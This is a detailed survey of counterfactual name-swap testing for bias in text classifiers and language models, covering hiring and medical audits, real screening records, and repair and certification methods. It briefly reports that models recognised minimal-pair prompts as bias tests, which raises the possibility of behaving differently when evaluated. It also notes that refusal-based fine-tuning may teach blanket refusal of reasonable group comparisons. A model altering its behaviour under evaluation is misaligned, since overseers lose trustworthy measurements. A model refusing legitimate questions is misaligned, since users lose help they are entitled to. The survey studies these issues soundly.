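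Chance could also easily produce hidden errors. *HInter* found errors on 14.61% of its inputs, and 16.62% of those errors were hidden, so hidden errors occurred on about 2.4% of all inputs. A model whose answer to the doubly changed text varied at random only that often could produce a similar rate. This concern applies to the prompted models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The trained classifiers in the study, such as BERT, normally give the same label each time.

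The 14.61% figure is not comparable with a flip rate for toxicity or sentiment either. Four of the five tasks involved legal documents, and two of those had 100 possible labels, so a classifier had many more ways to change its answer. Some models also performed poorly. GPT-3.5 scored 30.6% on a standard measure of accuracy for European Union laws, compared with 92.9% for film reviews.

### Failures that come back

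*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* has the largest experiment on how many failures disappear when tests are repeated. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. They left out papers that tested only for fairness, so the results are informative about the method rather than about discrimination. On average, 18% of tests failed, with 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes.

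They then repeated 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that inconsistent answers are not a major concern. That is fair if the aim is to collect faults, but less reassuring if the aim is to estimate a flip rate, because about 38% of the tests failed in half the runs or fewer. They also repeated only the failed tests, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the passed tests would have failed on another try.

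Repeating a test does not remove false alarms. Of the false alarms caused by a bad edit, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. If a misspelling turns "capital" into "apitpul", the two questions are different, and a model that answers them differently will keep doing so. Consistent flips on an asymmetric pair would look just as convincing as real discrimination.

Other false alarms came from comparing free-form answers. For example, a program may fail to recognise that two differently worded answers both mean "unknown", or treat "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when both correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I. This is much less of a problem in classification, and a task with three fixed labels produced no such false alarms.

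Passing the tests was a weak sign of accuracy. In about 27% of all tests, the model passed even though its answer to the original text was wrong.

### Do newer models flip less?

The most recent evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management*, which collected the models' answers in November 2026. It covers 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning and others without it. One of the models, Beam, came out in October 2026. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to give an opioid and, for most cases, whether the dose should be low or high. Each case appeared with eight identities, combining four races and two sexes, which the text either stated or suggested through a name.

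None of the 1,386 differences from a White man with the same symptoms was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In 237 of 238 comparisons on Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written cases, the researchers could rule out a difference in pain ratings of more than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The opioid results are less certain, because the first part of the study, with four models and six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration gave the White man the high dose in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%.

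This study also comes closest to comparing old and new models on the same texts. Q-Pain had found significant differences between groups with GPT-2 and GPT-3, while the 14 newer models tested on its cases showed none. The improvement may well be real, but the newer test also left out the sample cases that Q-Pain provides as worked examples for the prompt.

Other results don't fit a steady decline. In an earlier audit, the same researchers, Young and Matthews, found that swapping a patient's gender changed the triage decisions of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. In another experiment they cite, adding demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. These figures don't necessarily contradict the pain study, because a flip rate includes run-to-run variation and changes in both directions, which largely cancel out in the averages that the pain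 study compares.

Developers also run such tests. Young and Matthews cite one by researchers at Anthropic that varied people's demographic details across 70 decision scenarios to find discrimination before a model's deployment. Readers can't tell from the published flip rates whether models in general now change their predictions less often, because the rates come from different texts, prompts, sets of labels and kinds of edit, and only some have a baseline from repeated runs. To find out, researchers would have to run the same pairs with the same prompt, the same number of times, on each generation of models.

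## Name-swap tests in hiring and the record of real decisions

Economists ran name-swap tests on employers before anyone ran them on software. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago and published the results in 2004. As Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), résumés with distinctively White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% callback rate for Black names. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big US companies, in which distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points.

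An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so these experiments compared averages over many applications. A language model retains nothing between separate requests, so a tester can give it both versions and check whether its decision changes. In such a test, a résumé screener can be treated as a text classifier with the labels "callback" and "no callback".

### The same applications on fourteen models

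For each of 6,006 real job postings, Gao and colleagues made four pairs of candidate profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. The researchers ran the same pairs with the same prompt on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, which allowed a comparison across model generations that the medical tests lacked. Each model read one profile at a time, in the role of a hiring manager, and answered "yes" or "no".

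GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs (5.8%). The White name got the callback in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. The gap between the two callback rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by margins that remained significant after correction for testing many models, and the other six showed weaker gaps or none. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, 3.01 points. Its decision flipped on 15.2% of pairs, so about four fifths of the flips cancelled out. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

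The number of pairs makes the evidence for a reversal after 2023 look stronger than it is, because only one of the models dates from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models fairer first overshot and then settled. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with a gap of 2.12 points favoring White names in 2023, 0.61 favoring Black names in 2024 and no clear gap in 2026. But this trend rests on only three models, and the experiment did not vary how developers trained them.

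### Experiments that disagree

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about who benefits. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), Rozado showed 22 models two CVs at a time and asked for the better candidate. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave mid-sized open models 332,044 real job postings and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the callback. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers and select the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of the job description.

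| Experiment | Favoured by race | Favoured by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | White names | Men |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Black names, or no clear gap | Women, or no clear gap |
| An and colleagues | Black men scored lower | Women |
| Rozado | Not tested | Women, chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Not tested | Men, in most models |
| Wilson and Caliskan | White names, in 85.1% of tests | Men in 51.9% of tests, women in 11.1% |

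The age of the models explains only some of this. An and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo and still found that their models favoured women. Model size doesn't fully explain it either, because Rozado's 22 models included small open ones and all of them favoured women. The question Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked may matter more. A model choosing between a man and a woman described as equally qualified has little information besides their sex and the job. The answers followed occupational stereotypes, with fewer callbacks for women in male-dominated occupations and more in those associated with women.

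### How common the names are

Wilson and Caliskan's main result depends on which White names they compared with the Black ones. They attached names to 554 real résumés, matched them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked whether one group was overrepresented in the top 10% of matches. Résumés with White men's names appeared there more often than those with Black men's names in all 27 comparisons.

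In that test, the researchers chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large body of text, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they used White names about as rare as the Black names, the result reversed. Black names came out ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

Much of the apparent preference for White names may therefore be a preference for common names. The matching is imperfect, though, because the White names in the first set included "May" and "Hope", and counts of those words in ordinary text also include the month and the noun. Matching names for rarity is better for testing whether a model reacts to race, but using names in their natural proportions comes closer to what applicants would experience, since an applicant with a rare name loses the job whether the model reacts to the rarity or to the race.

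### One applicant at a time or several together

When Rozado asked the models to rate each CV alone from 1 to 10, women's CVs scored negligibly higher. The clear preference appeared only when the models had to choose between two CVs.

Each pair consisted of two different CVs for the same profession, and each model saw the pair twice, with the male and female names swapped the second time. A model that judged only the content would pick the same CV both times, choosing the man once and the woman once. The overall figure of 56.9% implies that the share of pairs in which the woman won both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. A tiny preference can produce this gap when the model is forced to choose. If two CVs are almost equally good, a difference of 0.05 in the model's assessment is enough to decide the winner, but it barely changes an average rating.

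Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question can also reverse the direction of bias. Models in an earlier benchmark about charitable aid had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage.

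None of the 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction. In hiring, ratings for Black names were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the difference in the aid benchmark, and callback rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points. This is compatible with the gaps that Gao and colleagues found. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the models in both studies, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the earlier test, but a gap that size in one of five models moves the average by only about 0.2 points.

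When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them as equal every time, and they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described both kinds of request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level. The models then rarely described the request as a test, and race still made no detectable difference. In hiring, a larger follow-up ruled out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four.

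An applicant's place in the list mattered at least as much as the name. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average, and most of Rozado's models also tended to choose the first CV. A tester who always lists the White applicant first would mistake this order effect for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake in a side experiment. Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups of names were on different applications. On shared applications, the difference was about 0.01.

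Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings, while Rozado made models choose one candidate, so forcing a choice may still create a gap between candidates a model would otherwise rank equally. Rozado also tested gender, while the reversal that Vohra and Ravikiran set out to test concerned race.

### Realistic prompts and strict cut-offs

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can look fair in a short test prompt but not in a realistic one. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to signal race and gender, and gave the models four different instructions not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less.

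They then added the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's page, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering only yes or no, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all settings, the largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with a single instruction. Whenever the added context produced a gap, the gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

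Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting those passages left the gaps about as large. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Asking the models to give reasons before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

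Part of the effect of context may come from a stricter cut-off. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt and 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few résumés are close enough to the borderline for a name to matter. If a Black name multiplies the odds of acceptance by a fixed factor, a factor that produces a 2-point gap at an acceptance rate of 87% would produce a gap of about 4 points at 40%. On this rough model, stricter selection explains some, but not most, of the rise to 11 points. An and colleagues' estimate of a one- to three-point difference in the chance of being hired also applies at a particular cut-off score.

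#### Reasons that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", whose government experience it considered transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government.

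Removing names would not solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left out the names and listed each candidate as a member of a college alumni network. Some were alumni of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others of Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also suggests prestige and region, so this swap alone can't show that the models reacted to race.

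#### Removing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop four open models from using race and gender at all. As a model reads, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The method changes them as follows:

1. Run the model on texts about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u that separates the groups.
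3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. While the model screens a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint along u and leave the rest of it alone:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. If texts about one group average 2 and texts about the other average 6, every activation moves to 4. The researchers did the same for gender. They took the directions from artificial decision scenarios, not résumés, so the results on résumés are a fair test of whether the method generalises.

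It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The gap for colleges also shrank, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This is their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting the bias. But with two groups of equal size and a gap of 12 points, raising one group to the level of the other would add only 6 points to the average, not 13.5, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

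The method also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of commercial services do not have. The test prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and all the résumés came from one field. Even so, the experiment limits what one can conclude from Vohra and Ravikiran's result, since they used minimal prompts. A newer model that shows no gap with a minimal prompt could still show one when the prompt includes an employer's own text.

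### Decisions about real applicants

Unlike these experiments, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed actual applicants, using the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers. It covers the recommendations the company's algorithms made on 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The study did not swap names or other attributes.

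The algorithms scored applicants on how they played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning, and did not read their résumés. Each position had its own model, and applicants who scored above 0.5 were recommended. Each model was trained on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, with random profiles from the company's database for comparison.

Bommasani and colleagues compared groups using the impact ratio, a group's recommendation rate divided by the rate of the most recommended group. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

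When positions were analyzed separately, however, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants, after correction for the number of tests. Pooling positions can hide such impacts. For example, if 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants are recommended for one position, and 30% and 50% for another, both groups have an overall rate of 50% when the positions receive equal numbers of applications.

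The affected positions received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's May 2026 summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives these figures as shares of applicants, but in the paper, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If the algorithms had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most recommended group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced. These totals leave out many people because about 60% of applicants had no race on record.

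The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation from any of them, more than independent decisions would produce. To learn whether these people had just applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had the company score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. This was also a counterfactual test, but it changed the job instead of the person.

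### What a swap misses and what a record cannot separate

A name-swap test could not have detected bias in the pymetrics algorithms, because their input contained no name. But the way people play a game can correlate with race, and a model trained on current employees may learn to score applicants higher if they play like whichever group already holds the job. The red car in Kusner and colleagues' insurance example works the same way. Résumés also have many features that correlate with protected attributes. Wilson and Caliskan cite a study in which women more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", men more often used words like "repaired" and "competed", and these differences correlated with hiring.

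Swapping names only at the final decision can also miss an effect the name had at an earlier step. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording varied with the name, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process that used the summaries, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An audit that compares only average callback rates could therefore overlook the effect.

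However, a record of outcomes cannot isolate a cause. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they could not tell how much of a gap reflected relevant differences and how much came from irrelevant features of the games. Differences in who applies for which position can also change the rates. A name swap avoids these problems by keeping the applicant's qualifications the same, provided the name changes nothing else that matters.

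A name-swap test and the record of real decisions can give opposite results for the same system. Suppose a screener accepts 50% of White applicants. A Black name raises an applicant's chances by 3 percentage points, but features less common among Black applicants, such as certain previous employers, lower the group's rate by 15 points, so the screener accepts 38% of Black applicants. A name-swap test would show a preference for Black candidates, while the impact ratio would be 0.76, low enough to suggest adverse impact. Findings that recent models favour Black names therefore do not show that Black applicants do better under automated screening.

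American employment law distinguishes between these two problems. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, and a consistent effect in a name-swap test is evidence of it, whichever group benefits. Such a claim usually also depends on the employer's intent, which a test of the software does not establish. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group, and the relevant evidence is group outcomes. Bommasani and colleagues trace the four-fifths standard to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and note that failing it can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. An impact claim also depends on whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need. The future of disparate-impact claims is uncertain because a 2025 executive order put this form of liability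 under scrutiny. While both theories remain available, the employer in the example could face a treatment claim from a rejected White applicant and an impact claim from rejected Black applicants over the same screener.

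## Training and certifying classifiers against flips

Developers can use the flips they find to repair the classifier, for example by adding the altered texts to its training data. Some methods also prove that a given set of swaps can't change the label. The measured improvement depends heavily on whether the final test uses new words and sentences or the same kind used in the repair.

### Three repairs for one toxicity classifier

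Garg and colleagues tried three repairs on the model that gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. They randomly chose 35 of 47 one-word identity terms to use in the repairs and held back the other 12 to test whether the benefit extended to them. They trained each version ten times on Wikipedia comments and measured the average score gaps on comments from another forum.

The simplest repair replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. Another adds swapped copies of the training comments, with the original labels. The third, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty during training when the two texts of a pair get different scores:

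total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary loss, which grows as the score f(x) moves away from the correct label y. The logit g(x) is the raw score that the model converts into a score between 0 and 1. The program makes x′ by replacing the identity terms in comment x at random. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The "gay" and "straight" sentences score 0.98 and 0.02, which correspond to raw scores of 3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. The "gay" sentence is harmless, so its ordinary loss is −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9. With λ = 0.05, the difference adds about 0.4 to the total loss. With λ = 5, it adds about 39, so removing the difference reduces the loss far more than correcting the predicted label does.

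| Version | Non-toxic comments, 35 training terms | Non-toxic comments, 12 held-back terms | Toxic comments, 35 training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

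The strongest penalty almost eliminated the gap for the terms used in training but reduced it by only about a sixth for other terms. Increasing λ a hundredfold made almost no difference to the gap for the other terms. The penalty works by making the model represent the listed terms alike. The average similarity between their embeddings was 0.25 in the original model and 0.87 with the strongest penalty, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. To protect another group, a developer would have to add its terms to the list and retrain the model.

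Training on swapped copies helped much less. The model still scored "Some people are gay" at 0.82 and "Some people are straight" at 0.11. Training on the copies rewards the model for predicting each label correctly, which can leave a wide gap between the scores of two versions of a text, whereas the penalty reduces that gap directly.

### Toxic comments that the repaired model missed

None of the repairs noticeably changed how well the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones overall. But among comments with identity terms, the versions with smaller gaps passed more harmless comments and missed more toxic ones.

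Garg and colleagues tested the original model and the version with the strongest penalty on toxic comments. The penalized model missed 83 comments that the original had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric partner and that none of the 20 did. Comments with an asymmetric partner are toxic because of the group they name, which the penalized model was trained to ignore.

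The other 56 of the 83, about two thirds, need another explanation. A likely reason is that identity terms previously raised the score, and without that increase some toxic comments fell below the threshold of 0.5. If so, lowering the threshold would recover some of them but cause more false alarms.

Garg and colleagues also tried to protect asymmetric pairs by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but this didn't work. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model uses the same embedding for a term wherever it appears.

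A mild penalty may be the better compromise. With λ = 0.05, the score gap on non-toxic comments halved, and the average difference between terms fell from 0.084 to 0.058 for true negative rates and from 0.082 to 0.078 for true positive rates. With λ = 5, the difference in true positive rates rose to 0.112.

### Retraining on generated texts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who developed ADF, added a random 5% of the discriminatory texts ADF had generated to the training data and retrained each classifier. They tested the retrained classifiers on a separate set that ADF generated from the test data, averaging about 156,000 discriminatory texts for each combination of classifier and attribute. For 60.2% of these texts, the prediction no longer flipped. Certified training, which lowers an upper limit on the model's loss over all permitted changes to a text, did about as well, at 61.0%.

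The test texts were new to the retrained classifier, but ADF had selected them because they flipped on the original one. Many probably lie close to the original's threshold, and retraining a network even on the same data shifts its scores slightly, so some flips would disappear without any added texts. To measure the benefit of the added texts, a developer would also need to retrain the classifier without them and compare the results. The developer should then run a new search on the classifier trained with them, because it may flip on texts that the original did not. The developer should also check accuracy, because a classifier can have no flips and still be inaccurate.

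The evidence from tabular data is stronger because Zhang, Wang and colleagues could test on random records instead of records selected by a search. Retraining reduced the share of discriminatory records by 57.2% on average. In the census data, the share fell from 10.88% to 2.26% for age but only from 9.75% to 6.15% for race.

Soremekun and colleagues repaired a sentiment classifier by adding labeled sentences from ASTRAEA's grammar to the training data. Adding 1% to 5% more data this way reduced violations on ASTRAEA's own tests by 76% on average, while accuracy fell from 87% to about 85.6%.

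They also tested the repair on sentences from Winogender, a dataset that does not follow ASTRAEA's grammar. They inserted the occupations that had caused the most violations into these sentences. The paper reports an average improvement of 45% in its introduction and about 51% in its results.

| Generated sentences added, as a share of training data | Fewer violations, ASTRAEA's sentences | Fewer violations, Winogender sentences with the five worst words |
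|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 39% |
| 5% | 93% | 50% |

The two sets of tests cover different swaps, so the comparison is rough, but most of the benefit from the extra 4% seems to be confined to sentences like the ones added. A generator has its own vocabulary, sentence patterns and mistakes, so when it supplies both the training and the test sentences, part of the improvement comes from the classifier learning these features, which won't help with ordinary text. The Winogender test avoids this problem only for sentence structure, because it uses words that the repair targeted.

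### fairBERTa

Qian and colleagues made changes earlier in training, to the text used to pretrain a language model. They used the rewriting model they had trained on PANDA to change references to gender, race and age in 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia text. They replaced passages instead of adding copies, so the collection stayed the same size. The model trained on the rewritten text, fairBERTa, has the same design as RoBERTa.

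They also tried a less demanding repair called fairtuning, which rewrites only the smaller dataset used to teach a pretrained model a particular task. The table gives the share of test texts whose label changed after rewriting, as a simple average of the published rates for five tasks. Some of these averages differ from those printed in the paper.

| Pretraining text | Task data | Average flip rate |
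|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 5.7% |
| Rewritten | Original | 4.7% |
| Original | Rewritten | 3.3% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 3.3% |

Rewriting only the task data had as much effect as rewriting everything. On sentiment, the published rates correspond to only eight, five, five and eight flips, too few to show a difference.

The same rewriting model produced the training and test texts. Because that model also corrects spelling and capitalization, a classifier trained on its output may learn to ignore those corrections. The classifier's flip rate would then fall even if it treated groups no more equally than before.

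fairBERTa had mixed results on tests that did not use the rewriting model. Qian and colleagues found significant links between groups and stereotyped concepts in 34.4% of one set of tests, compared with 53.1% for a RoBERTa model trained on the same amount of text. But fairBERTa did slightly worse on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart. It scored 56.2% and RoBERTa 54.3%, where 50% is ideal. The rewriting did not lower average task performance, which was slightly higher for fairBERTa (83.6) than for RoBERTa (83.0).

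### Further training of large language models

Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of hiring models while the models ran, but a developer can also train a large language model further. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) did this further training with questions that invite a prejudiced answer, such as whether men or women are lazier. They had six ways to alter each question. Four add a sentence before the question, such as a remark that the scenario is purely hypothetical. One rewords the trait, such as from "are dishonest" to "are not honest", and one reverses the order of the two groups.

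None of these changes replaces one group with another, so the altered questions do not form counterfactual pairs with the originals. They test whether a model avoids prejudiced answers however someone phrases the question. A model could pass and still give different labels to two comments that differ only in an identity term.

The training set had 2,695 such questions with fixed answers like "I can't answer that" and the same number of ordinary factual questions. After training, the share of unbiased answers rose from 54.7% to 88.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76.0% to 88.8% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 54.9% to 87.6% for a small DeepSeek model. Showing the models seven examples in the prompt instead of training them was much less reliable, and lowered the share to 40.8% for the 8B Llama model and 68.8% for the 3B one.

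The test questions differed from the training questions but were made from the same templates and the same six changes. Fine-tuning lowered scores on ordinary questions by at most 1.4 points. But those questions avoided comparisons between social groups, so the scores would not show whether a model had learned to refuse every such comparison, including a reasonable one about life expectancy.

Training unrelated to fairness can also make a model treat groups less consistently. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with a small model they had trained on 10,000 prompts that contained no references to people. The model treated groups almost alike but was not very helpful. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers improved,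 but the differences between groups grew.

The reward model was part of the cause. It gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt referred to a white person or a man, and the model trained with it learned to write different answers for different groups.

Demir and colleagues tried four ways to prevent this, using pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and deserved the same answer. One method, much like Garg and colleagues' penalty, penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. Another compares the quality of the answers instead of their wording. It takes the answer written for a man, changes the gendered words, and uses the reward model to score it under the prompt about a woman, alongside the answer written for her. The reward model's bias then affects both scores equally, so any remaining gap reflects a difference between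 the answers.

All four methods slowed the growth of the differences, but none stopped it. The penalty on word probabilities did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse on free text, where the model inserted remarks about the person's group. If a system returns only a label, the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests are the relevant ones. But if users also see the model's reasons, those explanations could treat groups unequally even when the flip rate is low.

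### Proving that no listed swap changes the label

If ten words in a comment each have eight listed substitutes, the comment has 9¹⁰ possible versions, or about 3.5 billion, which is far too many to test one by one. Certification is a proof that none of the listed substitutions, alone or together, changes the classifier's output.

One method, interval bound propagation, works with ranges instead of individual versions:

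1. For each number in a word's embedding, find the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes.
2. Calculate layer by layer how low and how high every number in the network could then go.
3. If the whole range of possible final scores lies on one side of the threshold, no listed substitution can flip the label.

For example, let the score be 2a − b, where a and b are the two numbers in a word's embedding. One identity term has the embedding (0.1, 0.2) and scores 0. Another has (0.3, 0.5) and scores 0.1. The method uses only the range of each number, 0.1 to 0.3 for a and 0.2 to 0.5 for b, so it calculates that the score lies between −0.3 and 0.4. This proves that there is no flip if the threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.3, the proof fails, even though both terms score well below it. A text may therefore lack a certificate even if its prediction never flips.

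Smoothing can also provide a guarantee. The program makes many randomly altered versions of a text and combines the classifier's outputs for them. In the simplest case, it replaces the identity term with each term on a list and averages the scores. The five sentences beginning "Some people are" score 0.98, 0.46, 0.28, 0.04 and 0.02. Their average is 0.356 whichever of the five the user submits, so swapping one listed term for another cannot flip the prediction.

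But the guarantee does not cover a sixth term, and the shared label can still be wrong. With a threshold of 0.3, all five harmless sentences would count as toxic. Averaging "That's so gay" with its counterparts would also hide the insult, as a placeholder does.

Ma and colleagues used smoothing to repair the models they had tested with MT-NLP. They defined the requirement as (ε, k)-fairness and reported that certifying it added modest overhead. The overhead is much greater for large language models. According to *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a smoothed model takes orders of magnitude more computation to run than the original, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed version.

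#### Does a guarantee for words help groups?

In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested whether certified training also makes error rates more equal. They trained classifiers on online comments labelled for toxicity and on biographies labelled by occupation. The standard substitution lists contain synonyms, not opposites, so "girl" could become "women" but not "boy". In another version, the researchers added gender pairs such as "he" and "she" to the lists.

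The table shows the results for their convolutional networks with interval bounds. The error differences are summed over groups and cover both false positives and false negatives for the comments, but only true positive rates for the biographies. For comparison, the last row shows a repair that removes gender associations from the word embeddings but provides no certificate.

| Training | Ranking quality, comments | Error differences, comments | Accuracy, biographies | Error differences, biographies |
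|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.787 | 0.131 |
| Certified, synonyms | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.743 | 0.127 |
| Certified, synonyms and gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.237 | 0.749 | 0.104 |
| Adjusted embeddings, no certificate | 0.951 | 0.525 | 0.767 | 0.106 |

On comments, certified training made error rates much more equal across groups, even when the synonym lists contained no gender pairs, so a guarantee about gender swaps can't explain the result. The classifier may have relied less on individual words in general. It may also have called fewer comments toxic, which would push false positive rates towards zero for every group. The drop in the sum of differences in false positive rates, from 0.197 to 0.005, also fits this second explanation. Pruksachatkun and colleagues warn that these measures don't account for quality, since a classifier that catches no toxic comments has equal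 true positive rates across groups.

On biographies, synonyms alone made little difference. Adding gender pairs helped, but the adjusted embeddings achieved almost the same result while losing less accuracy.

The network was provably correct under all listed synonym and gender-pair substitutions for 91.2% of comments and 71.1% of biographies. Even certifying every text would not ensure equal error rates, and neither does passing every swap test.

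### Statistical certificates for large language models

Interval methods need a model's internal numbers, and for large models the ranges become too wide to prove anything. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, therefore replace the proof with an estimate that needs only the model's answers. They start with a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention and put the same randomly chosen text in front of each. A bias detector then compares the model's answers. The quantity they estimate is

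C = P(D(L(P₁), ..., L(Pₛ)) = 0),

where P₁ to Pₛ are the prompts in a randomly drawn set, L gives the model's answer to each, and D is zero if the detector finds no bias. They draw many sets independently and calculate a confidence interval for C with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is designed to be cautious. If 45 of 50 draws show no bias, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. Even if all 50 show none, the true figure could be as low as 93%.

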